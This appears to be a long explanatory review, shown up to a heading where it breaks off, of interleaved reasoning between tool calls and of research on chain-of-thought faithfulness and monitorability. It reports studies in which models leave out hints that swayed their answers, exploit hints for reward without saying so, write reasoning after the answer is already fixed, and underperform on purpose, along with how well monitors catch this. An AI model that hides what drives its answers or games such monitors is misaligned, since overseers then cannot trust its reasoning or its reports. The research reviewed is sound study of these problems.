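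Anthropic requires developers using its models to return every block of reasoning unchanged within a sequence of tool calls. Developers never see the raw text, so each block carries an encrypted copy that Anthropic's servers decrypt when the block comes back. Any text a developer writes into an empty block has no effect. On the newest models, changing an earlier message can make the request fail, because the reasoning that follows no longer matches the conversation that produced it.

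Customers can lose reasoning even if their software returns all of it. If they switch from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 mid-conversation, Anthropic drops the earlier reasoning because the new model can't read it. On Anthropic's own service, switching in the other direction preserves the reasoning. If customers turn reasoning on or off between a tool call and its result, the service disables reasoning for that request without returning an error.

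### Paying to read the reasoning again

The cost of rereading kept reasoning grows quickly with the number of calls. Suppose a model writes 200 reasoning tokens before each of four tool calls. The request that returns the first result contains 200 reasoning tokens, the next contains 400, and the last two contain 600 and 800. The model writes 800 reasoning tokens but rereads 2,000:

200 + 400 + 600 + 800 = 2,000

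With *n* calls and *r* reasoning tokens before each, the number of reread tokens is

*r* × *n* × (*n* + 1) / 2

Doubling the number of calls therefore roughly quadruples the rereading. The next table uses Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens, before discounts.

| Tool calls | Reasoning written | Price of writing it | Reasoning reread | Price of rereading it |
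|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 tokens | 3.2 cents | 2,000 tokens | 1.6 cents |
| 20 | 4,000 tokens | 16 cents | 42,000 tokens | 34 cents |
| 100 | 20,000 tokens | 80 cents | 1,010,000 tokens | $8.08 |

Rereading is a minor cost over four calls, but over a hundred it costs ten times as much as writing the reasoning. Providers reduce this cost by storing the part of the prompt they have already processed and charging less to reuse it. If stored tokens cost a tenth of the usual price, the $8.08 would fall to about 81 cents, excluding any storage charge. Returning the reasoning unchanged also helps, because dropping a block changes the text from that point on and the provider has to process the rest again.

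Removing the reasoning from later requests would save the model from rereading it, but the model would still have to write it. Total computation could even rise if the model then had to work out the same things again.

The reasoning also takes time. At 50 tokens per second, 200 tokens before each of four calls add 16 seconds. vLLM's *Interleaved Thinking* warns that the feature increases both token use and delay, but gives no measurements. The warning holds when the alternative is making the same calls without reasoning. But an agent that avoids several wrong calls by reasoning could finish sooner, and one that would otherwise have reasoned at length before the first call might use no more tokens overall.

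*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that reasoning made up 46–68% of a Gemma model's output and 29–41% of a Qwen model's, depending on the task. Much of the rest was tool calls. If those calls stayed the same, removing all of the Qwen model's reasoning would cut its output by at most about two fifths.

### Claude's settings in late 2026

Developers no longer need to request reasoning between Claude's tool calls. Every Claude model that decides when to reason can also reason after a tool result, and the newest models always keep this reasoning separate from the visible text. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, can't reason between tool calls.

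An agent may work for many minutes before it has an answer, so some Claude models also write progress updates for the user. Just before a tool call, the model writes what it has found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's example, the user has reported that a login test fails after an hour. The model explains that the program never renews an expired token and says it is about to edit the file responsible.

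A response can contain progress updates without reasoning between calls, or the reverse. A setting still in testing lets developers show the updates and hide the reasoning. The user sees a summary of each update, usually a sentence or two, but the customer pays for the full version. The model may skip any update, and it writes fewer of them at higher effort settings and in long chains of calls, when users are likely to wait longest. An update may also appear only after a pause of several seconds.

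An update, like an early plan, may let the user notice a mistake, but it adds tokens and doesn't make the agent finish earlier. Anthropic's guide gives no figures on whether people act on the updates.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a further setting, "between tools", that turns off the reasoning before the response. Progress updates still appear between calls, and if the request involves no tools, the model answers without reasoning first. This is the least reasoning that Sonnet 5.5 allows, and it isn't available at the two highest effort settings. At 50 tokens per second, skipping 500 tokens of reasoning before the first call would send that call 10 seconds sooner, but the model would choose it without any written reasoning.

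Two warnings in Anthropic's guide suggest that tool use can suffer when models don't reason. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the tool doesn't run. Claude Haiku 5.5 may skip a call it needs if the developer also asks for output in a structured data format.

### Whether every call needs its own reasoning

One stretch of reasoning can support several actions. If an agent has worked out that it needs to fill a kettle, heat it and measure the temperature, it may not need to reason again before each step. Cheng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason only when its earlier reasoning was no longer enough.

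Their method starts with a successful transcript and tests each stretch of reasoning after the first. It removes that stretch and measures how much less probable the model's original actions become:

*d* = average log-probability with the reasoning − average log-probability without it

The average is over the tokens in an action. If a one-token action has a probability of 0.90 with the reasoning and 0.85 without it, *d* is about 0.06. The method leaves the reasoning out only if *d* stays below a set limit for the current action and every later one. It checks later actions because a plan may have no effect on the next step but determine what happens five steps later. The researchers then train the model on the shortened transcripts and apply the same test to its successful attempts during reinforcement learning.

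The table compares this with ordinary training on full transcripts, followed by reinforcement learning. Token counts are for reasoning only.

| Test | Ordinary training | Selective reasoning | Turns with no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 74.6%, 2,073 tokens | 73.3%, 1,403 tokens | 70% |
| WebShop | 52.0%, 2,702 tokens | 53.4%, 535 tokens | 56% |
| AppWorld | 65.3%, 3,545 tokens | 65.1%, 1,900 tokens | 52% |
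| DeepSearch (questions that need searches) | 35.8%, 2,163 tokens | 35.0%, 822 tokens | 6% |

Reasoning fell by 32–80%, and success rates changed by less than 1.5 points. On three of the tests, the trained model acted without reasoning more than half the time. On DeepSearch, it still reasoned on 94% of turns and saved tokens mainly by reasoning more briefly each time. A search result often contains something the model couldn't have predicted, whereas many steps in a shopping task or an experiment follow from a plan.

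The savings came from the training. When Cheng and colleagues only prompted the original model to reason sparsely, it used about as many tokens as before on most tests, and far more on DeepSearch. Training can also make the model skip too much reasoning. One variant cut reasoning on WebShop to 124 tokens, but success fell to 46.0%.

The method never removes the reasoning before the first action, so these results are weak evidence about Sonnet 5.5's "between tools" setting, which removes that reasoning. They also exclude the tokens in tool calls and tool outputs, so the total bill would fall by less than the table shows.

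### Few comparisons at equal length

An experiment to show that the position of reasoning matters would give the same model the same tools and number of reasoning tokens, then compare using all the tokens before the first call with spreading them across the task. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. Most published comparisons test reasoning between calls against no reasoning there, so the interleaved version also gets more reasoning tokens.

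In He and colleagues' main experiment, a small Qwen2.5 model scored 38.3% on AIME 2024 after learning to reason between runs of code, compared with 15.0% for a version that learned to run code without reasoning. The gain on MATH-500 was smaller, from 65.6% to 70.4%. These results are useful for deciding whether an agent should reason at all, but the experiment didn't include a model that did all its reasoning first, and such a model might have gained as much.

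They also varied the number of reasoning tokens allowed at each step. More tokens helped up to a point, but on hard problems a very small allowance could be worse than none because it cut the reasoning off before it was useful. An equal-length test would therefore need to cover several lengths. If the total is small, dividing it among ten calls could leave too few tokens for each, even if interleaving works better with a larger allowance.

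The same uncertainty affects *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), which tests a system of agents on visual puzzles. With a private scratchpad for thoughts, the system solved 57.5% of puzzles within two attempts. Without it, the system solved 51.75% and cost 32% less. According to the paper, the extra tokens alone might explain the scratchpad's benefit.

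Researchers may be unable to match token counts even when they want to. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports this problem, though it compares one agent with several rather than interleaved reasoning with reasoning up front. When one Gemini 2.5 Flash agent had a budget of 10,000 thinking tokens, the paper's "self-count" of the tokens the agent used was only 1,267. The counts that providers report didn't allow a fair comparison either, so the researchers matched the requested budgets, which can still leave two systems doing very different amounts of reasoning.

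## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A chain of thought can be sensible and correct but have little to do with how the model got its answer. Researchers have no direct measure of faithfulness, so they test narrower questions, such as whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, and whether the answer was already determined before the model started writing. The same model can do well on one test and badly on another, so anyone who claims that its reasoning is faithful needs to specify the test.

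### Two routes from prompt to answer

When a model writes its answer, it can read both the prompt and its own reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe faithful reasoning as a route that runs through the text:

prompt → reasoning → answer

Unfaithful reasoning adds a shortcut, prompt → answer, that bypasses the text. They set three conditions for a faithful chain, in which *P* is the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer:

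- Sufficiency: *H*(*A* | *C*) is low. Someone who reads only the chain has little uncertainty (*H*) about the answer.
- Completeness: *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0. Once someone has read the chain, the prompt gives almost no further information (*I*) about the answer.
- Necessity: changing *C* changes *A*.

The paper calls these conditions logically independent, but the second follows from the first. The information that the prompt adds is

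*I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) = *H*(*A* | *C*) − *H*(*A* | *P*, *C*)

and this can't be larger than *H*(*A* | *C*). A chain that ends "so the answer is B" leaves almost no uncertainty about the answer. It therefore counts as complete, even if it never mentions the remark in the prompt that made the model choose B. To catch that kind of omission, researchers have to know what was in the prompt and look for it in the text.

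Jia and colleagues also estimate the conditions inside real models, for example by measuring how strongly the answer responds to small changes in the tokens of the prompt and of the chain. They checked these estimates on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sensitivity measure ranked the two models in the same order, but another measure, which blocks the answer's access to the chain, reversed the order. With only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

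### One hint, from prompt to score

Hint tests check whether the written reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran them on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA.

Suppose the question is where the composer of *The Magic Flute* died, and the options are (A) Salzburg, (B) Prague, (C) Vienna and (D) Berlin. Without a hint, the model chooses C. The researcher picks a wrong option at random, here B, and asks again with an extra line claiming that a Stanford professor of music history believes the answer is B.

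| Answer with the hint | What the reasoning contains | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| C | Anything | Excluded, because the answer didn't change |
| D | Anything | Excluded, because the new answer isn't the hinted one |
| B | "The professor is an expert, so I'll go with Prague." | Influenced, faithful |
| B | "Mozart was in Prague in 1791, the year he died, so it must be Prague." | Influenced, unfaithful |

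The score is

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

If the model switches to the hinted option on 30 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 12 of those, it scores 40%. The other 70 questions, most of the test, don't affect the score. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and many also failed to mention the cue in those cases.

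### Rates from 25% to 90%

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). For instance, they arranged a prompt's sample answers in a pattern or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention these cues. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay otherwise critical of this literature, agrees that the experiment rules out the simplest causal diagram, in which the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

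*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. In a separate experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

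Young's rates are mostly higher, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests three explanations: the new hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and the judge accepted more as an acknowledgment. The next table shows how much the rates depend on the judging method. In the first method, Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the reasoning depends on the hint. In the second, any chain that contains a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", counts as an acknowledgment, and three other models judge the rest.

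| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
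| Someone stole the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the chains that followed the professor mentioned the professor, but in almost half of them the judge didn't think the text presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

Young concludes that models acknowledge social pressure less readily than rule-breaking. Some of the gap may come from answers that changed for other reasons. A sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong option to position A. Answers switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%, which is a rough estimate of how often this happens without persuasion. If 186 of the switches under each other hint also happened without persuasion, and none of those chains mentioned the hint, the true acknowledgement rate would be about 50% for the earlier conversation and 84% for the stolen key. The gap would shrink from 44 points to 34.

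Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful chains were longer than faithful ones, whereas Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness. Both findings could be true because Young compared models with each other, from MiniMax-M2.5 (a median of 827 reasoning tokens and a 73.1% faithfulness rate) to OLMo-3-7B (3,818 tokens and 56.9%). A given model's longer chains could still be less faithful than its shorter ones, even if models that write more are no less faithful overall.

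Young also searched for hint-related words in the reasoning and in the final answer. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, although a short reply that names an option wouldn't normally explain how the model chose it. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

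### Omissions that may be harmless

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that failing to mention a hint doesn't make written reasoning unfaithful, because a summary can leave things out and still be accurate about the rest. Equating omission with unfaithfulness assumes that a model's internal computation could be written out as a neat sequence of steps that includes every influence.

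Whether a model mentions a hint also seems to depend on whether the hint looks suspicious. Young cites a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary prompts without planted hints.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extends the objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by testing hints that take work to use. Anthropic's hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down, so there was little reason to expect them in the text. In one of METR's 131 hints, two colleagues discuss a riddle about a donkey eating a long piece of pasta, and one mentions that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. The model has to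 notice this, work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and add 4 to get 15.

METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems that have whole-number answers, and kept only those that the model had failed all ten times it tried. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue and not from a lucky guess. METR collected 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decipher without written reasoning. Only three of these runs plausibly lacked both the main steps and an admission that the model had used the clue.

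This result depends on a lenient definition, under which a chain passes if it shows the calculation, even if it claims that the numbers came from a dream. When METR asked only whether the chain mentioned the clue, the models weren't reliable even with complex clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues at all, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That prompt may have made the models more open about what they were doing.

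METR argues that for safety monitoring, whether a reader can detect the behavior matters more than whether the model states it in its reasoning. OpenAI's o3 read each question, chain and answer without seeing the clue, and judged whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that had, including 99% of those with the simplest clues, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. Even at this accuracy, false alarms would be a problem if the behavior were rare. If 100 runs in 100,000 used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 and wrongly flag about 3,800 runs that hadn't used one.

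METR's argument applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and there are fewer of these as models improve. Gemini 3 Pro could already answer most of Greenblatt's two-step questions without writing any steps.

### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

Researchers test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. According to Young, the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. Forcing a model to stop reasoning early, which researchers do to measure redundancy, is a version of the same test.

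Corrupting a chain can give a misleading picture of which steps matter. Garcia (2026) showed this in *The Last Word Often Wins* using GSM8K, whose solutions typically end with a line such as "The answer is 24." When Garcia gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model these solutions with errors in the final third, accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed only the answer line before introducing the same kind of errors, accuracy fell by only 4 points, so most of the apparent importance of the last steps came from a single line that the model could copy.

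In another test, Garcia paired correct reasoning with a wrong answer line. Models with about 7 billion parameters followed the line so often that their accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed it 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only 1%, so larger models may not have this weakness. The models were also reading finished solutions rather than writing their own. Garcia recommends that anyone who corrupts chains first measure the model's accuracy on the question alone, note where the chain states its answer, and then test every position instead of just one.

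### Decorative on easy tasks, needed on hard ones

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) take a chain of reasoning that led to a correct answer, put an error in one step, delete everything after it and make the model continue. The deletion prevents the model from copying the answer from a later line. The error might be a 7 in place of a 2 in a word problem, or a statement that rules out the correct option in a multiple-choice question. If the final answer is now wrong, the model has followed the error.

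The table shows how often this happened, with each model's normal accuracy in parentheses. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

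Gemma's and Llama's answers depended more on the written reasoning when the task was harder. On easy word problems, Gemma nearly always recovered the right answer, whatever the altered step contained.

The three columns aren't quite comparable, because the GSM8K errors were changed numbers or operators while the others were misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations for Gemma. Misleading statements on GSM8K led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, so the kind of error doesn't explain the low GSM8K figure. Changed numbers in multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task, led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

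Using a statistical model of all these results, they attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. This exaggerates the contrast between the two, because about 60% of their data for the hardest level, multistep arithmetic, comes from changed numbers. Misleading statements on the same task caused a wrong answer only 18.6% of the time, 46 percentage points less than changed numbers did, and the calculation attributes most of that difference to difficulty.

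The comparison within MMLU is more convincing because the question format and the kinds of error stay the same. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Human readers also checked a random sample and found smaller differences in the same direction, with rates of 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard.

R1-Distill-7B's results are harder to interpret because it rarely followed the errors, even on tasks where its normal accuracy was low. It may have ignored the text, or read it carefully enough to spot the mistake, in which case the chain was part of the process that produced the answer. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases with a judge model, but the share it labeled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions. The test therefore gives good evidence that the text matters when the model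 answers wrongly, but only weak evidence that it doesn't when the model answers correctly.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found a similar effect of difficulty without inserting any errors. They had small Qwen3 models continue 50 times from each step of their own reasoning chains and recorded how often the models reached the original answer. A step that sharply changes that share matters to the answer. Chains for the difficult AIME problems almost always contained at least one such step, while chains for GSM8K and MATH-500 contained one less often.

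Even when some steps in a chain of reasoning clearly produced the answer, it is hard to tell from the wording which ones did. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching the final answer didn't change. It later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Capable language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible.

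### Answers that form before the reasoning

Researchers can use a model's internal activity to predict its answer before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded this activity at the last token before the reasoning and built a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activity to predict the final answer. They tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on four sets of yes-or-no questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task that benefited most from written reasoning.

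The smallest Qwen model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right with reasoning, yet the probe predicted its answers almost perfectly, including the wrong ones, so the probes weren't just detecting the truth.

To test whether a model's leaning toward "yes" or "no" before it starts writing affects its answer, Cox and colleagues shifted its internal activity toward one or the other while it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and the reasoning changed to fit. In one case, the model justified its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But they applied the shift at every token of the reasoning and the answer, so the experiment shows that activity in this direction influences the answer, but not that the model's leaning before it wrote did. When they tried this on a reasoning model, few answers changed.

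Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But on the anachronism questions, reasoning that argued for the wrong answer changed more than half of every model's answers. The models were already likely to give a particular answer before they wrote any reasoning, and they didn't need the reasoning to give it, but the reasoning could still change it.

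In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They tracked each chain from start to finish with a probe, by forcing an early answer, and by using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the text so far pointed to an answer. They call reasoning "performative" when the probe or the forced answer reveals the model's choice well before the text does.

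The paper's main measure compares how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise along the chain. A value near zero means the text keeps pace with what is happening inside the model. For R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and 0.012 on the harder GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind even on hard questions. The paper describes GPQA reasoning as genuine, which fits R1 much better than gpt-oss-120b.

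In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe was at least 90% confident of R1's answer from the start and never dropped below that. In one chain, about the meaning of "New World Order", R1 writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence never changes. But an early guess can still be worth checking when the probe's confidence is high. In a chain about a line of Python code, the probe reaches 90% confidence in one answer, then at step 38 R1 writes that Python 2 and Python 3 differ, and both the text and the probe switch to another answer. Stopping at 90% would have given the wrong answer.

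Moments of backtracking and sudden realization made up 2.0% of the steps in chains where the probe was consistently confident and 4.5% in the others. This difference is less clear-cut than the paper's abstract suggests, which says such moments occur "almost exclusively" in chains where the probe's confidence shifts a lot. They are therefore an unreliable sign of real uncertainty.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, checked at each reasoning step whether the model's internal activity gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether the text had stated that answer yet. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two results matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal had already stopped changing while the reasoning continued.

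The 61.9% isn't a faithfulness score. If a model can predict its answer a few steps before writing it, the measure counts each of those steps as a mismatch, even when the derivation is faithful. The scores also vary in a way that is hard to explain by differences in how models reason. On MMLU-Pro, three Qwen2.5 models that differ mainly in size scored 0.895, 0.193 and 0.897.

Li and colleagues also report that agreement was lowest where written reasoning helped accuracy most, which seems to contradict the finding that harder tasks produce more genuine reasoning. But the correlation was moderate (−0.42), depended heavily on one planning benchmark, and was no longer statistically significant when they compared ranks instead of values.

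Their experiments on the text are more persuasive. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points when they replaced the steps that came after the internal signal had settled, while replacing neighboring or random steps reduced accuracy more. Cutting the chain at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. In these models, which had at most 32 billion parameters, much of the reasoning written after the answer appeared settled had no measurable effect on it.

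## How length and interleaving affect faithfulness

A shorter chain of thought could be less faithful because it leaves out the reasons for an answer, or more faithful because it contains less text that the answer doesn't depend on. The evidence on length is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. There is much less evidence on interleaving, and no published study seems to directly compare the faithfulness of interleaved and think-then-answer reasoning.

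### Whether later steps matter less

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a step's influence on the answer depends on its position. They took worked solutions, put an error in one step, deleted every later step and measured how much less strongly the model favored the correct answer. The margin *m* is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the best alternative, and a step's influence is

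100 × (*m* with the intact chain − *m* with the error) / |*m* with the intact chain|

If the error cuts the margin from 4 to 1, the influence is 75. A negative figure means the error made the model more confident in the correct answer.

The three tasks, with 100 examples each, were GSM8K word problems, logic puzzles about invented creatures such as wumpuses, and strings of nested brackets for which the model supplies the next closing bracket. The three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and were not specially trained to reason at length. The table gives the average influence of a step and the position where influence peaked.

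| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8 steps) | 96.7, step 6 | 96.1, step 5 | 61.5, step 6 |
| Brackets (12 steps) | 3.0, step 11 | 9.5, step 11 | 12.5, step 9 |
| Logic puzzles (16 steps) | 20.6, step 16 | 84.3, step 16 | −52.5, step 11 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that influence peaks 70–85% of the way through a chain and then fades, but only three of the nine peaks fall in that range. Four come later, including two at the last step, after which there is no text left to show a decline. The peak is also, by definition, the step with the highest average influence, so later steps score lower whether or not influence really declines.

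Deleting the later steps causes another problem, because the model loses the rest of the solution when the error is in step 2 but keeps most of the correct work when the error is near the end. A low score for a late step may therefore mean only that the earlier steps were enough, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. A high score for a late step may come from copying, since the wrong number is close to the answer, and Garcia found that models of about this size often copy a wrong answer line.

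The differences between models are clearer than the fading. Gemma solved 99% of the logic puzzles but became more confident of the correct answer when a step was wrong. Its influence score was negative even at its peak (−22.9) and later fell to −120.2. Gemma's result for brackets is hard to interpret, because the paper gives its accuracy as 0% but also states that the influence scores cover only examples the model got right.

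These chains had at most 16 steps, so the results can't show what happens over thousands of tokens. Li and colleagues' replacement experiments are better evidence that late text in longer chains can have little effect, because the replacements left accuracy almost unchanged.

### Unfaithful reasoning and unnecessary reasoning

A step can be unnecessary without being unfaithful. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure the two properties separately. First, a capable language model identifies which earlier steps each step logically needs. The researchers then compare the tested model's predictions for a step when it can read all the earlier steps, only the needed ones, or none. This gives two scores:

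unfaithfulness = dependence on steps that weren't needed / total dependence

inefficiency = dependence within steps that don't lead to the answer / total dependence

Suppose a model reasons in three steps that Mozart composed *The Magic Flute*, was born in Salzburg and died in Vienna, then gives Vienna's population. In made-up units, the Salzburg step depends on the first step by 2, the Vienna step depends on the first step by 3, and the answer depends on the Vienna step by 4. The Vienna step also depends on the Salzburg step by 1, for no logical reason. The total is 10, so that illogical dependence makes unfaithfulness 10%. Inefficiency is 20%, because the Salzburg step's dependence of 2 goes into a step that nothing later logically needs.

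Liu and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that combine facts from several documents. The inefficiency and unfaithfulness scores both changed when the researchers altered the prompt. When they told Qwen3-30B to avoid unnecessary reasoning on MATH problems, inefficiency fell from 35.6% to 17.7% and the average response from 601 tokens to 481. When they gave it the answer and told it not to mention this, the unfaithfulness of the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0%. With free-form reasoning instead of numbered steps, it rose from 9.2% to 18.5%.

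The main finding is that models were less certain of answers that depended on steps outside the stated support. The correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Some of this correlation probably comes from the measure itself, because a model that is almost certain of its answer usually makes nearly the same prediction whichever steps it reads. Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

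The unfaithfulness score also doesn't detect when a model takes its answer straight from the question. In that case, the answer hardly depends on any reasoning step, and the score becomes a ratio of two very small numbers.

Liu and colleagues then removed unneeded steps from the models' own correct responses and trained the models on the result, while also encouraging them to rely on the needed steps. The table compares this method with ordinary training on correct responses, using Qwen3-4B on MATH.

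| Version | Unfaithfulness | Inefficiency | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3% | 13.3% | 654 | 75.7% |
| Ordinary training | 19.8% | 16.8% | 641 | 78.2% |
| Combined training | 18.3% | 11.8% | 616 | 78.8% |

Combined training improved both scores relative to ordinary training, so brevity and faithfulness don't have to conflict. But the gain in faithfulness was small, and on this benchmark the trained model was still slightly less faithful than the original.

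### Longer chains are easier to monitor

Someone reading a chain of thought to catch misbehavior doesn't need a full account of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor, in this case another language model, can predict a particular property of a model's behavior, such as whether the model used a hint or cheated on a coding task. The score multiplies the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears, with an adjustment for answers that a hint didn't cause. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81.

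Monitorability doesn't require complete faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The chain of thought omits part of the computation, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the reasoning. Conversely, a chain of thought can contain the relevant information in a form that the monitor can't understand.

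OpenAI ran 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, monitoring worked much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final output. OpenAI varied the models' effort settings, which gives better evidence about the effect of length than comparing chains that happened to differ in length. That may be why the result differs from the hint tests by Chen and colleagues, in which the unfaithful chains were longer.

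Longer reasoning can also replace a larger model. OpenAI found that a small model at high reasoning effort could nearly match the ability of a large one at low effort while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and the slight loss of ability a "monitorability tax". The comparison doesn't include waiting time, and OpenAI trained each size of model only once, so part of the pattern could be due to chance.

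Chance also affects tests that compare answers with and without a hint. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI ran each problem 30 times in each condition and originally kept every problem on which the hint seemed to have any effect. Many of those effects were noise. In one evaluation, monitorability seemed to drop late in training, but by then the model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, so the monitor had little to detect. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. The 2025 results on length predate this correction.

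### How unused text and useful disclosure grow together

A longer chain can contain more text that the answer doesn't need and still tell a monitor more. Suppose a hint has influenced a model, and each step has an independent 2% chance of mentioning it. A 10-step chain mentions the hint at least once with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

For a 50-step chain, the probability of disclosure is about 64%, more than three times that for a 10-step chain. If the model needed 5 steps in either case, redundancy rises from 50% to 90%. The monitor needs only one mention, which may be in a step that has no effect on the answer.

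Redundancy measurements therefore can't show which text is safe to delete if someone also uses the chain for monitoring. A sentence such as "the professor is probably right" may add nothing to the solution, so an early exit could remove it.

In real reasoning chains, disclosures of what influenced the model are not spread evenly. If they appear in the opening lines, a monitor loses very little information when the rest is cut.

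### Models trained to be brief

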